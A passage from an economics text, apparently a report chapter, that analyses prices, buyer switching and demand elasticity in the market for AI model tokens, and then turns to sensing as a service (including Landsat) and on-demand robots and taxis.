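*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of these sellers. It uses OpenRouter's public data on each model's price, starting in July 2023, and daily use, which is reliable from January 2025. It also uses records of what firms bought from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. Three of the four economists, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a version based only on the OpenRouter data in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

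OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of its recent tokens. The service handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's model service processed in the second quarter of that year alone. OpenRouter's usage data is therefore better evidence of how buyers behave when switching is easy than of any seller's share of the whole market.

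The number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. During 2025, the number of models rose from 253 to 651 and the number of makers from 43 to 85. These are running totals, so they include sellers that have left. Nearly all the new makers release their models' weights. The number of closed-model makers stayed at ten from April onwards.

Entry was uneven across models. In the month to early December 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one. Buyers of a less popular open model may have no choice of seller, even though any firm with enough GPUs could start hosting it.

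### The fall in price at constant quality

To compare prices at constant quality, Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each level of an eight-benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The price of a model as good as GPT-4, the best model available in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, enough to take a price of $30 per million tokens to 3 cents.

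Benchmarks miss some of what users value, and makers can train models to do well on them, so the true fall in price may be somewhat smaller. It would have to be ten times smaller to change the conclusion much. The journal article attributes the fall to better training methods, which get the same quality from a smaller model, to better chips and serving software, and to competition.

Buyers used the thousandfold fall in prices to move to better models. During 2025 the average price they paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The median score of the tokens they bought, on the index's scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 in December.

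Few buyers chose the highest-scoring models. In December, nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, while the best available scored over 0.7. Willingness to pay also varied by type of work. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing, about 17 cents for translation and about 16 cents for legal work.

### Why buyers choose dearer models

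Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 87 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same score, after allowing for features such as their age and the length of text they can handle. They round this to 90 per cent. Their introduction gives the open models' share of tokens as "consistently below 30%", but their weekly figures show about 25 per cent in January 2025, 45 per cent in August and 25 per cent again in December. Open models' share of spending must be much smaller, because if closed tokens cost eight times as much, a quarter of the tokens would bring in about 4 per cent of the money.

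Weighted by use, open-model prices changed in 10.5 per cent of weeks and closed-model prices in 0.9 per cent. Closed models mostly kept their launch prices for as long as they were sold, and their successors often started at the same price. Hosts of the same open model charged widely different prices, in some cases with a standard deviation 1.7 times the average. These hosts differ in speed and reliability, but only speed was clearly related to price, so some buyers seem not to shop around.

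Premise 5 therefore holds well for buyers happy with an open-weight model from one of the crowded hosts. Most tokens come from closed models, though, and whether the premise holds for them depends on why buyers pay more. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as failing less often halfway through a long task. If so, competition is working through quality instead of price. As the example of the $5 repair shows, a sensible firm could then ignore a tenfold difference in price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, similarly notes that code saving a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars it costs. Alternatively, buyers may distrust unfamiliar makers, worry about privacy or stay with what they know, and closed-model makers may charge more because of this.

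*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used 27 weeks of data to February 2026 to study how readily buyers switch between open and closed models. A 10 per cent rise in one product's price increased the use of another product in the same group by about 1.3 per cent, and of a product in the other group by less than 0.1 per cent. An open model can thus be very cheap without putting much competitive pressure on a closed one.

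The prices of individual models barely moved in Lisk's data, so he had to combine models into 20 broader products, such as one maker's flagships. A product's average price can change just because buyers switch between its models. He also had to assume the total market size. The contrast between the groups held under different assumptions about that size, which makes it more reliable than his estimate of how strongly buyers respond to a product's own price.

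Even though switching was easy, slightly more than half of firms on Azure used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the rest gave nearly all their work to one. But the leaders changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December had about 60 per cent of tokens, and none had existed in February.

That kind of turnover overstates how often buyers switch from one maker to another. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals' models hardly changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week, helped by being free in a popular coding app, without slowing the growth of the other leaders. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary study that the larger one replaced, had already found that some releases mainly bring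 in new use and others mainly take it from existing models.

Closed models showed some sign of price pressure in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its July cuts only three weeks after launch, when it and Anthropic were under pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models to justify their prices. Luna's prices fell by 80 per cent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. OpenAI credited its engineering, including work that cut the cost of serving a model by 20 per cent, but that saving alone would not cover the price cut.

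At the top of the range, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 and $40, and their predecessors both cost $10 and $50. Equal prices could result from fierce competition or from each firm matching the other to avoid a price war, so they do not show how much of the saving reaches buyers.

### Paying to wait and paying to hurry

DeepSeek runs its own research when customer demand is low. Sellers without enough research of their own can offer a discount to customers willing to wait. OpenAI's November price list has six speeds of service for GPT-6.2 Astra.

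| Service | Output price per million tokens | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch: the customer hands over many requests and collects the answers later | $20 | 50% |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 60% |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 70% |
| Standard | $40 | 100% |
| Fast | $80 | 200% |
| Ultrafast | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 | 300%, then 600% |

Anthropic also charges half price for batches. It charges double for a fast mode that runs Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

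Selling at half price can make sense because an idle GPU costs nearly as much as a busy one. The earlier provider's GPU costs $2.42 an hour and rents for $3.00. If customers use it 60 per cent of the time, the provider collects an average of $1.80 an hour and loses money. Filling the other 40 per cent with half-price work adds $0.60 an hour, leaving the provider two cents an hour short of breaking even.

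Work that can wait also reduces the number of machines a seller needs. Suppose a seller needs 100 GPUs for twelve daytime hours and 40 for twelve at night. If 30 GPUs' worth of the daytime work can wait until night, the seller needs only 70 at all hours. Sail, a company that hosts models for long-running background jobs, says it offers discounts because a longer deadline lets it place work on efficient capacity.

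OpenAI's Flex service resembles Amazon's interruptible machines. It costs half the standard rate, but OpenAI may refuse requests when capacity is short. According to OpenAI's *Flex processing* guide, customers pay nothing for a refused request and can try again later or pay the standard rate. OpenAI is winding Flex down and will not offer it on new models. Background requests are easier to plan around because they come with a stated time window.

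Customers can also pay extra for what OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises will be more consistent speed, even at peak times. Large firms can buy capacity in advance, priced in dollars per minute, through OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. As in a take-or-pay contract, the buyer bears the risk that the capacity goes unused.

These menus do part of what moving prices do in premise 4. The standard price is the same at noon and at midnight, and customers ration themselves by how long they are willing to wait. But the discounts do not follow idle capacity. Both companies take exactly half off for batches, on cheap and expensive models, in shortage and in surplus. A discount based only on spare capacity would vary, so the sellers probably have another motive too.

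### Why sellers offer menus

TSE Reflect's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, summarises work by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin on how a seller of model output would set prices if it knew that its customers differed but not which customer was which. A firm may use a model for hundreds of tasks of different value, but its behaviour can be summarised by a single quantity, its overall demand for AI capacity. The seller can therefore offer packages of different sizes and let each customer choose. Heavy users then often pay less per token, although they spend more in total.

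An example with two customers shows why sorting them is profitable. A small law firm wants 10 million tokens a month and would pay up to $4 per million. A publisher wants 100 million and would pay up to $2.50 per million. The tokens cost the seller $1 per million to produce.

With one price, the seller does best at $2.50 per million tokens. Both customers buy, and the profit is 110 × $1.50 = $165. With a menu, the seller can charge $4 per million tokens and $250 for a package of 100 million. The law firm has no use for the package, and the publisher won't pay $4, so the profit is 10 × $3 + 100 × $1.50 = $180. The extra $15 comes from the law firm, which now pays $4 per million instead of $2.50.

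A menu can also serve customers whom a single price would exclude. If the publisher would pay only $1.20, the best single price is $4, which earns $30 and excludes the publisher. A menu with a $120 package earns $50 and serves both. The law firm pays $4 in either case. Whether a menu helps buyers therefore depends on how many would have bought at a single price.

A menu of speeds works the same way, with delay in place of size. A bank that needs to check a payment in seconds won't choose the batch service, however cheap it is, so the seller can lower the batch price without losing the bank's business. This could give the seller a reason to keep batch customers waiting even when it has free machines, since the bank might switch from the standard service if the batch service always answered at once. The published prices are consistent with sellers wanting both to use idle time and to sort customers.

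The law firm in the first example would be better off if the publisher could sell it some tokens for $3. Because tokens can't be resold, the seller can keep its menu of prices. Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts case by case, so no one else can see what the largest buyers pay, and the market falls short of the definition of an open market.

### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that total coal consumption rose sharply after Watt's steam engine cut the coal needed per task. Many people in the AI industry expect the same pattern, known as the Jevons paradox, to hold for tokens. If they are right, pooling machines and competing on price would reduce the computing needed for each task but still fill more data centres.

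Whether a price cut raises total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^ε and total spending by 2^(ε − 1), so spending rises only if ε is above 1.

Take a firm that buys 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million and so spends $100. The price then halves.

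| Elasticity | Tokens bought afterwards | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 million | $71 |
| 1 | 200 million | $100 |
| 1.11 | 216 million | $108 |
| 1.5 | 283 million | $141 |

If the price per token halves, a firm with a demand elasticity of 0.5 finds some new uses but keeps most of the saving. At an elasticity of 1.5, so many more tasks become worth automating that the firm's bill rises by 41 per cent.

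The same threshold applies to GPU time if the price falls because each token needs less computing. If the computing per token halves, total GPU time rises only if the number of tokens more than doubles. If the seller instead cuts its profit margin, each token takes as much computing as before, so any increase in tokens raises GPU time. A price cut alone does not show which of these happened.

Demirer and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.11. They compared hosts selling the same open-weight model on the same day, adjusted for each host's usual popularity, and measured how token volume changed when a host changed its price. The standard error is 0.22, so the plausible range is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

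The estimate also doesn't show whether total spending rises when prices fall, because a host that cuts its price can take sales from other hosts. Suppose two hosts sell 100 tokens each, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent and gains 11 tokens, all from the other. Its elasticity is 1.1, but the market still uses 200 tokens and spends less. OpenRouter's software may account for part of the measured response by automatically sending requests to the cheaper host. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is well below their estimate and that a short-run paradox is unlikely. Lisk's average of 0.78, which rises to 1.10 under another assumption about market size, is also for single products. *State of AI* reaches a similar conclusion about demand as a whole, except where people found many new uses for very cheap models.

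An elasticity of 1.11 is oddly low for sellers of the same model. By the textbook formula, a seller facing it would charge about ten times its cost, which is hard to believe of hosts in such a crowded market. More likely, customers take weeks or months to react, while the study measures day-to-day changes. The longer-run response is probably larger, but the study can't estimate it. Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility of a larger response, since firms need time to decide where to use a model at all.

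A large discount in summer 2026 seemed to show a much stronger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI's Terra and Luna models cost 60 and 90 per cent less than at launch for most of a 19-day offer. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1 and higher spending on both models.

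Two facts in OpenRouter's account weaken that reading. About three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, so much of the rise may have been switching. When the offer ended, only OpenAI's permanent cuts remained and both prices doubled, yet average use of the two models over the next six days was 38 per cent higher than during the offer. The models were only weeks old and still gaining customers, so some of the original jump would have happened at any price. The offer does show that a deep discount can make developers try a model. About a third of the customers who used one during the offer used it again in those six days.

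According to Fortune (2026), the price of a token across the industry has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models has risen. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, reports in *Jevons or Bust* that the price per token on OpenRouter fell to about a third of its earlier level while paid use grew, but concedes that the cause is hard to tell.

Better models could explain the growth in token use as easily as lower prices could. Suppose the price falls by 90 per cent and spending doubles, so that buyers use 20 times as many tokens. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be 1.3. But if better models had tripled demand, the lower price would explain only a 6.7-fold increase, and the elasticity would be 0.82. A Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1, so the totals alone cannot show whether there is one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents*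 (2026) cautiously describes the combination of falling prices and growing use as "consistent with" a rebound.

Prices at constant quality have fallen sharply, but the price of the best model has moved unevenly. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Google's flagship went from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5. Buyers who moved up to such models chose to pay more per token.

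Full data centres are even weaker evidence. The H100 shortage of early 2026 shows that demand for computing grew faster than supply, which could happen at any elasticity if enough new uses appeared. Some of the GPUs were also training models, which token prices don't measure. The rise in rents during the shortage shows how fast efficiency must have improved for sellers that cut token prices without giving up margin. If rent rises by 38 per cent, as it did for one-year H100 contracts, and the token price halves, a GPU has to produce 2.8 times as many tokens an hour to keep rent at the same share of revenue.

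A cleaner test would need token prices to fall for a reason unrelated to what the models can do. The GPU surplus reported in late November 2026 could provide that test if it lasts, because hosts with spare machines would have reason to cut the price of models that customers already know.

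## Sensor readings on demand

Sensing as a service means selling measurements, or the use of the device that takes them, to people who don't own the device. A company that sells measurements takes each reading once and can then sell any number of copies at almost no extra cost, whereas a company that sells model output has to run a GPU for every answer. Renting out the device has different economics from selling the data, because a camera, for example, can point in only one direction at a time.

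### Buying the data or renting the device

A customer who rents a sensor decides what it measures and when, whereas a buyer of recorded data gets what the owner chose to collect. A farmer who buys a satellite image taken on Tuesday, for example, can't ask for a sharper image or one of the same field on Wednesday.

Distefano, Merlino and Puliafito (2012), in *Sensing and Actuation as a Service*, proposed renting out sensors and actuators through the cloud, as companies already did with computers and storage. Actuators are devices that act on their surroundings, such as a motor that opens a valve. Owners of phones and other devices would decide whether, how and when to lend them.

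A year later Distefano, Merlino and Puliafito (2013), in *Exploiting SAaaS in Smart City Scenarios*, described what a customer would get under the 2012 proposal, which they abbreviate as SAaaS. The renter controls a virtual sensor, a software version of the device with adjustable settings, while others may use the same hardware through their own virtual sensors. One of the paper's examples is a city's security cameras, which normally just send video. Unlike someone who bought only the recorded video, a renter could load software onto the cameras to detect movement, sense whether people are present or measure the light. The renter could also choose whether to analyse the video on the camera, which reduces data transmission, or send it elsewhere for analysis.

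Owners join by picking a provider and negotiating their reward, and the provider then configures the device. They can leave at will, so a renter's software has to cope with sensors that vanish, much as users of Amazon's spot machines have to cope with losing machines. Distefano, Merlino and Puliafito (2015), in *A framework for device-centric sensing cloud*, call their approach "device-centric", in contrast to "data-centric" approaches, which only gather and process readings. Montella (2012), in *SIaaS-Sensing Instrument as a Service*, proposed something similar for scientific instruments, which distant research groups would share over the internet.

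### Owners, publishers and buyers

*Sensing as a Service Model for Smart Cities* (Perera, Zaslavsky and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known plan for selling the data. The plan has four roles. The owner decides whether to offer a sensor's readings and on what terms. A publisher lists the sensors, passes buyers' offers to the owners and takes a commission. An "extended service provider" gathers data from several publishers and can choose the sensors for a request such as "measure pollution in Canberra". The buyer pays for the result, or deals directly with a publisher if the buyer has the skills.

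Perera and colleagues give the example of Mike, whose new refrigerator has a door sensor and a reader that identifies the products inside. An ice-cream maker offers him $2 a month or a 3 per cent discount for access to the freezer's readings, and he takes the discount because he likes the ice cream. The discount is worth more than the $2 only if he buys more than $67 of ice cream a month. A cheese maker offers $1 a month or 4 per cent off, and Mike takes the payment because he doesn't like its cheese.

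Their city example is rubbish collection. Sensors in each bin report how full it is. Cheap, low-powered sensors pass their readings to a transmitter on a street light or on a passing bus or rubbish truck. The council uses the data to plan its truck routes, recycling companies use it to predict how much waste is coming, and health inspectors can supervise the work with fewer visits.

Suppose the sensors cost $50,000 a year and the readings are worth $30,000 to the council, $15,000 to a recycling company and $10,000 to the inspectors. None of them would pay for the network alone, but together they gain $5,000 by having it. However, each has a reason to understate what the readings are worth, in the hope that the others will pay more. If the inspectors claim the readings are worth only $4,000 to them, the total falls to $49,000 and the city gets no sensors.

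### One reading, many buyers

Sharing GPUs makes use of their idle time, while sharing sensor readings avoids duplicate equipment. A weather station that takes one reading an hour is idle for nearly all of it, but this does no harm because nobody needs a reading every second. The waste comes when neighbours who can't get its readings install a second station next door. *Combining Cloud and sensors in a smart city environment* (2012) notes that separate administrations generally set up their own monitoring systems.

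Suppose a weather station costs $1,200 a year to own and maintain, and each buyer of its readings adds $2 a year for billing and data transfer.

| Buyers | Cost if each owns a station | Cost of one shared station | Shared cost per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,202 | $1,202 |
| 10 | $12,000 | $1,220 | $122 |
| 100 | $120,000 | $1,400 | $14 |

Sharing saves far more with sensors than with GPUs. In the earlier example, a hundred independent services still needed 260 GPUs, whereas a hundred farms need only one station, even if they all check it at six in the morning. Distance limits this sharing, since a wind reading is of little use to a farm in another valley.

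Pointing a satellite is a rival service, because a satellite aimed at one place can't photograph another at the same time. Suppose a satellite can photograph ten places each time it crosses a region, and 30 customers place orders after a flood. If they all want to see the same town, one image serves everyone. If they want 30 different valleys, only ten can be served on that crossing, and customers must outbid others or wait for a later one. Floods and wars bring in many orders at once, so an operator that wants to avoid queues needs more satellites than it can keep busy in an ordinary week.

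A rented camera can be partly rival because two customers can run different software on the same video but can't point the camera in different directions at the same time.

### What to charge for a copy

A copy costs the weather station's owner $2, but selling copies at $2 would never recover the $1,200. Suppose that of the 100 possible buyers, 10 would pay $150 a year and 90 would pay $10.

| Price | Buyers | Income | Cost | Profit |
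|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 | $200 | $1,400 | –$1,200 |
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $1,400 | –$400 |
| $150 | 10 | $1,500 | $1,220 | $280 |
| $150 for hourly readings, $10 for a daily summary | 100 | $2,400 | $1,400 | $1,000 |

The seller's best single price excludes 90 people who would each gain $10 from something that costs $2 to provide. The two-part menu, like the token sellers' menus, can serve everyone if the big buyers need hourly readings rather than the summary.

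Resale is a bigger threat to a seller of readings than to a seller of tokens, because a wind reading is as useful to the buyer's neighbour as to the buyer, while a model's answer to one firm's question is rarely worth much to another firm. If one big buyer passes the hourly readings on to everybody else, the station's owner collects $150 and loses more than $1,000. Owners can forbid sharing in the contract, though breaches are hard to detect. They can also sell readings that go stale quickly. Somebody about to spray needs this hour's wind speed, so a copy that arrives tomorrow won't help.

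Premise 5, that competition passes savings to buyers, does not hold reliably here. If a rival puts a second station in the same valley, each owner can win customers by undercutting the other until the price nears $2, and at that price neither can recover the cost of a station. Eventually one of them gives up. The remaining owner can then charge much more, since no customer will spend $1,200 on a station to avoid a $150 bill. Competition can last when sellers offer different things, such as sharper images or faster delivery. Otherwise someone has to pay for the sensor in another way, and for many sensors taxpayers have done so.

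### Readings that buyers can't check

A buyer cannot tell from a soil-moisture reading of 23 per cent whether the sensor is working and still in place, whereas a firm that rents a GPU can test it with a program whose speed the firm already knows. Perera and colleagues list accuracy and credibility among the open problems, because buyers may base expensive decisions on the data.

If buyers can't tell good readings from bad, they will pay only for average quality. Suppose a careful owner spends $1,200 a year on a sensor station and a careless one spends $400. The careless owner can sell at a price that wouldn't cover the careful owner's costs, so careful owners leave and average quality falls.

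One remedy for faulty readings is to compare sensors with their neighbours. If three rain gauges on one street show 12, 13 and 40 millimetres, the third is probably faulty. *Combining Cloud and sensors in a smart city environment* describes this as a way a city could get good service from cheap, noisy devices. An inspector is worth paying to check a shipload of wheat, but would cost too much for a reading worth a fraction of a cent. A market that had eliminated duplicate sensors would have no neighbours to compare, so some of the duplication that looks wasteful is useful for checking.

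### People who are measured but not paid

Perera and colleagues regard the owner's right to refuse as the main protection for privacy, and add that publishers should remove names and exact locations. These measures protect the owner but do much less for other people the sensor picks up, such as Mike's family and anyone else who opens the freezer.

In another example, a company pays for permission to put motion and weather sensors in a children's park owned by the state government. It sells predictions of crowd movements to mobile stalls and shops for children's products. The government, the company and the shops have agreed to the deal, but the families in the park have not agreed and receive nothing. Renting out a security camera to detect people's presence raises the same objection, because the sign on the wall mentioned only security.

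Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality, and market prices leave it out. Cheap copying makes the harm from selling sensor readings worse, because a hundred companies can buy the same record of a family's habits and nobody can reliably get the copies back. Refusing to sell may not help a household much. If most houses on a street sell their electricity readings, a buyer can make a good guess about the rest.

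### What Landsat images did for gold miners and scientists

The best evidence on what shared readings are worth comes from Landsat, a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth since 1972. Each image covers an area about 115 miles on each side.

Landsat photographed some blocks of land years later than others because of clouds and technical failures. *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj 2022) used these delays to study gold exploration. Significant discoveries in a region nearly doubled after Landsat mapped it, and the share made by newcomers rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. An earlier draft, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj 2015), covers discoveries from 1950 to 1990 and puts the gain at about $17 million per mapped block over fifteen years. It also estimates that discoveries by small exploration companies rose 5.8-fold and those by large ones 1.7-fold.

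Nagaraj argues that the images made exploration less risky. Suppose a deposit would be worth $50 million and a site has a 10 per cent chance of holding one, so exploring it is worth $5 million on average. A large company that can explore it for $4 million goes ahead, but a small one that has to hire equipment and experts, and so would spend $8 million, does not. If an image raises the chance at a promising site to 22 per cent, exploring there is worth $11 million and both companies will do it. Large companies could often afford aerial surveys already, so they learned less from the images. Small companies gained only where property rights and regulation were reasonably secure.

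The study compares regions with and without images, so it shows the value of the data but not how best to sell it. Landsat's later history is more useful on that point. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. After the programme returned to the government in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. A typical study of change over time in three places needs at least six images, so the cost of those six fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if another team already had some of them.

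Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 scientific papers that used Landsat to the areas they studied. They reasoned that easier access would matter most for areas that already had many clear images in 1985. After 1995, the number of papers on those areas tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. The number of Landsat papers also grew faster than the number of other papers in earth and environmental science, so general growth in the field doesn't explain the result.

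Most of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. Papers by teams that had not used Landsat when its images were expensive introduced 3,982 new places to the literature, compared with 1,965 for papers by teams with an experienced user. One Chinese study tracked a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan, a subject Western users of the images had probably not thought of.

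The price cut and the permission to share took effect at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. If only the price had changed, and the number of papers stands for the quantity of images, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9, and the private operator could have earned more by charging less. If ten teams shared each image, however, the cost per team fell to $250 and the elasticity was only about 0.4. The ban on sharing may therefore have been profitable for the operator but harmful to science. In 2008 the government put the images online for free, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports a substantial rise in downloads.

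Landsat therefore supports part of the argument for on-demand services. Cheap access to expensive equipment did let smaller players take part. But a public owner provided it, and the number of Landsat papers stopped growing during the period of commercial sale.

### Satellites to order

Private companies do well selling images that Landsat doesn't provide, such as sharper or more frequent ones, or ones of a place the customer chooses. Planet (2026), which photographs the Earth daily, reports that its revenue rose 58 per cent to $116.1 million in the quarter to July 2026. *What BlackSky Technology (BKSY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Byerly, 2026) reports that Planet's smaller competitor BlackSky, which sells analysis as well as images, had third-quarter revenue of $42.8 million, up 118 per cent.

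A seller's annual revenue can depend heavily on a few government customers. In the third quarter of 2025, BlackSky's revenue from images and analysis fell 8.6 per cent to $15.8 million. Stonegate Capital Partners (2025) attributes this mainly to an expected cut in orders from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs America's spy satellites, and to uncertainty about the US budget.

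Some customers want more certainty than they get from ordering one image at a time. Planet's *Delivered Record Quarterly Revenue of $94 Million, up 42% YoY* mentions a one-year contract, worth at least $10 million, to provide a foreign defence and intelligence customer with "dedicated capacity". Customers who reserve capacity avoid queuing but lose some of the savings from sharing it.

Other governments buy their own satellites. SatNews' *Satellogic Reports Record Revenue and Largest-Ever $37 Million Sovereign Satellite Order* (2026) reports an order for "sovereign" satellites, which a government controls itself. By utilization, the measure used for GPUs, this looks very wasteful. A satellite 500 kilometres up passes over the ground at about 7 kilometres a second, so it crosses a country 1,000 kilometres wide in under two and a half minutes. With two crossings a day, it would be over its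 owner's territory for about 0.3 per cent of the time, far below Cast AI's figure of 5 per cent for GPUs.

Governments have reasons to accept this. An operator may serve another customer first, and it knows where its customers are looking. It may also have to stop serving them. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a commercial satellite image programme for several days. Like the firms that hold on to idle GPUs, a government that buys its own satellite is paying for insurance that on-demand services don't provide, however low their price.

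### Why general sensor marketplaces stayed small

Marketplaces where anyone can sell any kind of sensor reading have not grown in the same way. Perera and colleagues named Xively as an existing service for sharing sensor data, though they thought it fell far short of the publisher they had in mind. Xively began as Pachube, a site for sharing live readings openly. Its owner, LogMeIn, turned it into a service for manufacturers of connected products and sold it to Google in 2018 for $50 million.

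The example of Mike's refrigerator suggests why the original idea is hard to make profitable. At $2 a month each, a thousand refrigerators would cost the ice-cream maker $24,000 a year, while Perera and colleagues put the cost of a conventional survey of a thousand people at about $8,000. The refrigerator readings cover the whole year and avoid errors of memory, but they don't show why somebody switched brands. If the publisher took a 20 per cent commission, it would earn $4.80 a year per household from the deal. That would have to cover recruiting Mike, answering his questions, removing his personal details and collecting the money. Most other buyers would have no use for the ice-cream maker's readings, so the publisher could spread these costs over only a few sales.

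Coverage is another obstacle, because a weather forecaster needs hundreds of rain gauges spread over a region and gets little value from one. Buyers stay away until the network is large, and sensor owners have little reason to join until there are buyers. Satellite companies don't face this problem because one firm pays for the whole fleet, decides where it flies and vouches for the quality of the images.

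Some networks have avoided this problem by collecting a single kind of reading. Weather Underground, a forecasting service, receives data from more than 200,000 privately owned weather stations without paying for most of it. The owners bought the stations for their own use, so sending the readings costs them almost nothing, and in return they get access to other people's readings. GEODNET uses receivers owned by its members to sell corrections that make satellite positioning more precise, and Hivemapper makes maps from drivers' dashboard cameras. Both reward device owners in their own cryptocurrencies.

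Those rewards can attract owners before there are customers, but they are poor evidence of demand. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 owners $20 worth of cryptocurrency a month, or $200,000 in all, while customers pay $30,000 a month for the data. The other $170,000 depends on people buying the currency, perhaps because they hope it will rise. If they stop, the network can pay the owners only $3 a month each, about what Mike would get if he took the cash from both companies.

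## Physical work on demand

Actuation as a service means selling a physical result, such as a clean floor, or the time of the machine that produces it. A taxi ride or a sprayed field serves one buyer at a time, whereas any number of people can buy the same weather reading. Distefano and colleagues' 2012 proposal covered actuators as well as sensors, but most of today's trade grew out of older businesses such as taxis, tool hire and contract manufacturing.

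Whether a seller charges by the hour or by the job determines who pays when the work goes slowly. Suppose a robot cleans a warehouse floor in three hours when the aisles are clear and five when pallets block them. At $40 an hour, the warehouse pays $120 or $200, so it has a reason to clear the aisles. At a fixed $150 a night, the robot's owner earns $30 more than the hourly rate would bring or $50 less, and has a reason to send a faster robot or to clean less thoroughly. Sellers tend to charge by the job only when they can predict how much work it will take. A taxi app can quote a fare before the ride, but most firms that rent out humanoid robots charge by the day.

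### The cost of moving the machine

Ant Group could wake a sleeping model in a few seconds and hand a GPU to another job. A robot needs a van.

Suppose an inspection robot costs $200 a day in depreciation, interest and upkeep, and can work 12 hours a day. Two factories each need it for four hours a day. Moving it costs $60 an hour, and each move includes 15 minutes for loading, unloading and restarting.

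| Arrangement | Moving time per day | Total cost per day | Length of the robot's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factory owns a robot | none | $400 | 4 hours each |
| One robot, factories 15 minutes apart, there and back daily | 1 hour | $260 | 9 hours |
| One robot, factories 2.5 hours apart, there and back daily | 5.5 hours | $530 | 13.5 hours |
| One robot, factories 2.5 hours apart, a full day at each in turn | 2.75 hours | $365 | 10.75 hours |

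The nearby factories save 35 per cent by sharing a robot. Sharing would cost the distant ones more than owning a robot each, and the day would be too long. With a daily trip there and back, sharing stops saving money once the drive takes more than 85 minutes. If the distant factories can wait a day between inspections, the robot makes half as many moves and they save $35 a day.

Nearby customers therefore matter more than total customers. If D free taxis are scattered at random over each square kilometre, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is

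1/(2√D) kilometres.

With one free taxi per square kilometre, the nearest one is on average 500 metres from a customer, and with four it is 250 metres. A company that quadruples its fleet in one city therefore halves the empty drive to each customer. Adding the same number of cars in another city does not shorten the drive to customers in the first.

Sites also differ, so a cleaning robot needs a map of each building, and someone has to identify obstacles such as glass doors and steps. This preparation costs the same whether the robot then works there for a day or a year, which favours long stays.

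Wear on a robot also depends on where it works. An hour on gravel costs the owner more than an hour on carpet, but at an hourly rate the customer pays the same for both unless the owner inspects the returned machine and adjusts the charge.

Physical work also carries more liability, because a robot can injure a guest, while a failed computing job usually wastes only time and money. If one cleaning job in 5,000 leads to a $50,000 claim, the price of every job has to include $10 to cover claims. The seller and the customer also have to agree on who is at fault for hazards such as a wet floor.

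### Taxis and driverless taxis

Taxi rides were sold on demand before computing time was. Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared taxis with UberX, Uber's standard service, in five American cities. They measured either the share of working time or the share of miles driven with a paying passenger on board, and counted Uber drivers as working whenever the app was on.

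| City | Measure | Taxis | UberX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Time | 32% | 46% |
| San Francisco | Time | 39% | 54% |
| New York | Time | 50% | 51% |
| Los Angeles | Miles | 41% | 64% |
| Seattle | Miles | about 39% | about 55% |

Averaged over the cities and both measures, UberX drivers had a passenger 38 per cent more often than taxi drivers, so they could earn the same revenue per hour with fares 28 per cent lower (1 − 1/1.38 = 0.28). In Los Angeles, taxis drove 1.46 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, while UberX drivers drove 0.56.

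Cramer and Krueger think the app's better matching of drivers to passengers, Uber's larger fleet, fares and driver numbers that rise at busy times, and taxi licensing rules all contributed to the gap. Many taxis cannot legally pick up passengers outside the area that licensed them, so a taxi that takes someone to the next town has to come back empty. Long taxi shifts do not seem to explain the gap, because UberX drivers who worked at least seven hours did as well as the rest. In New York, the streets are probably so crowded with taxis and customers that hailing a taxi works nearly as well as using an app.

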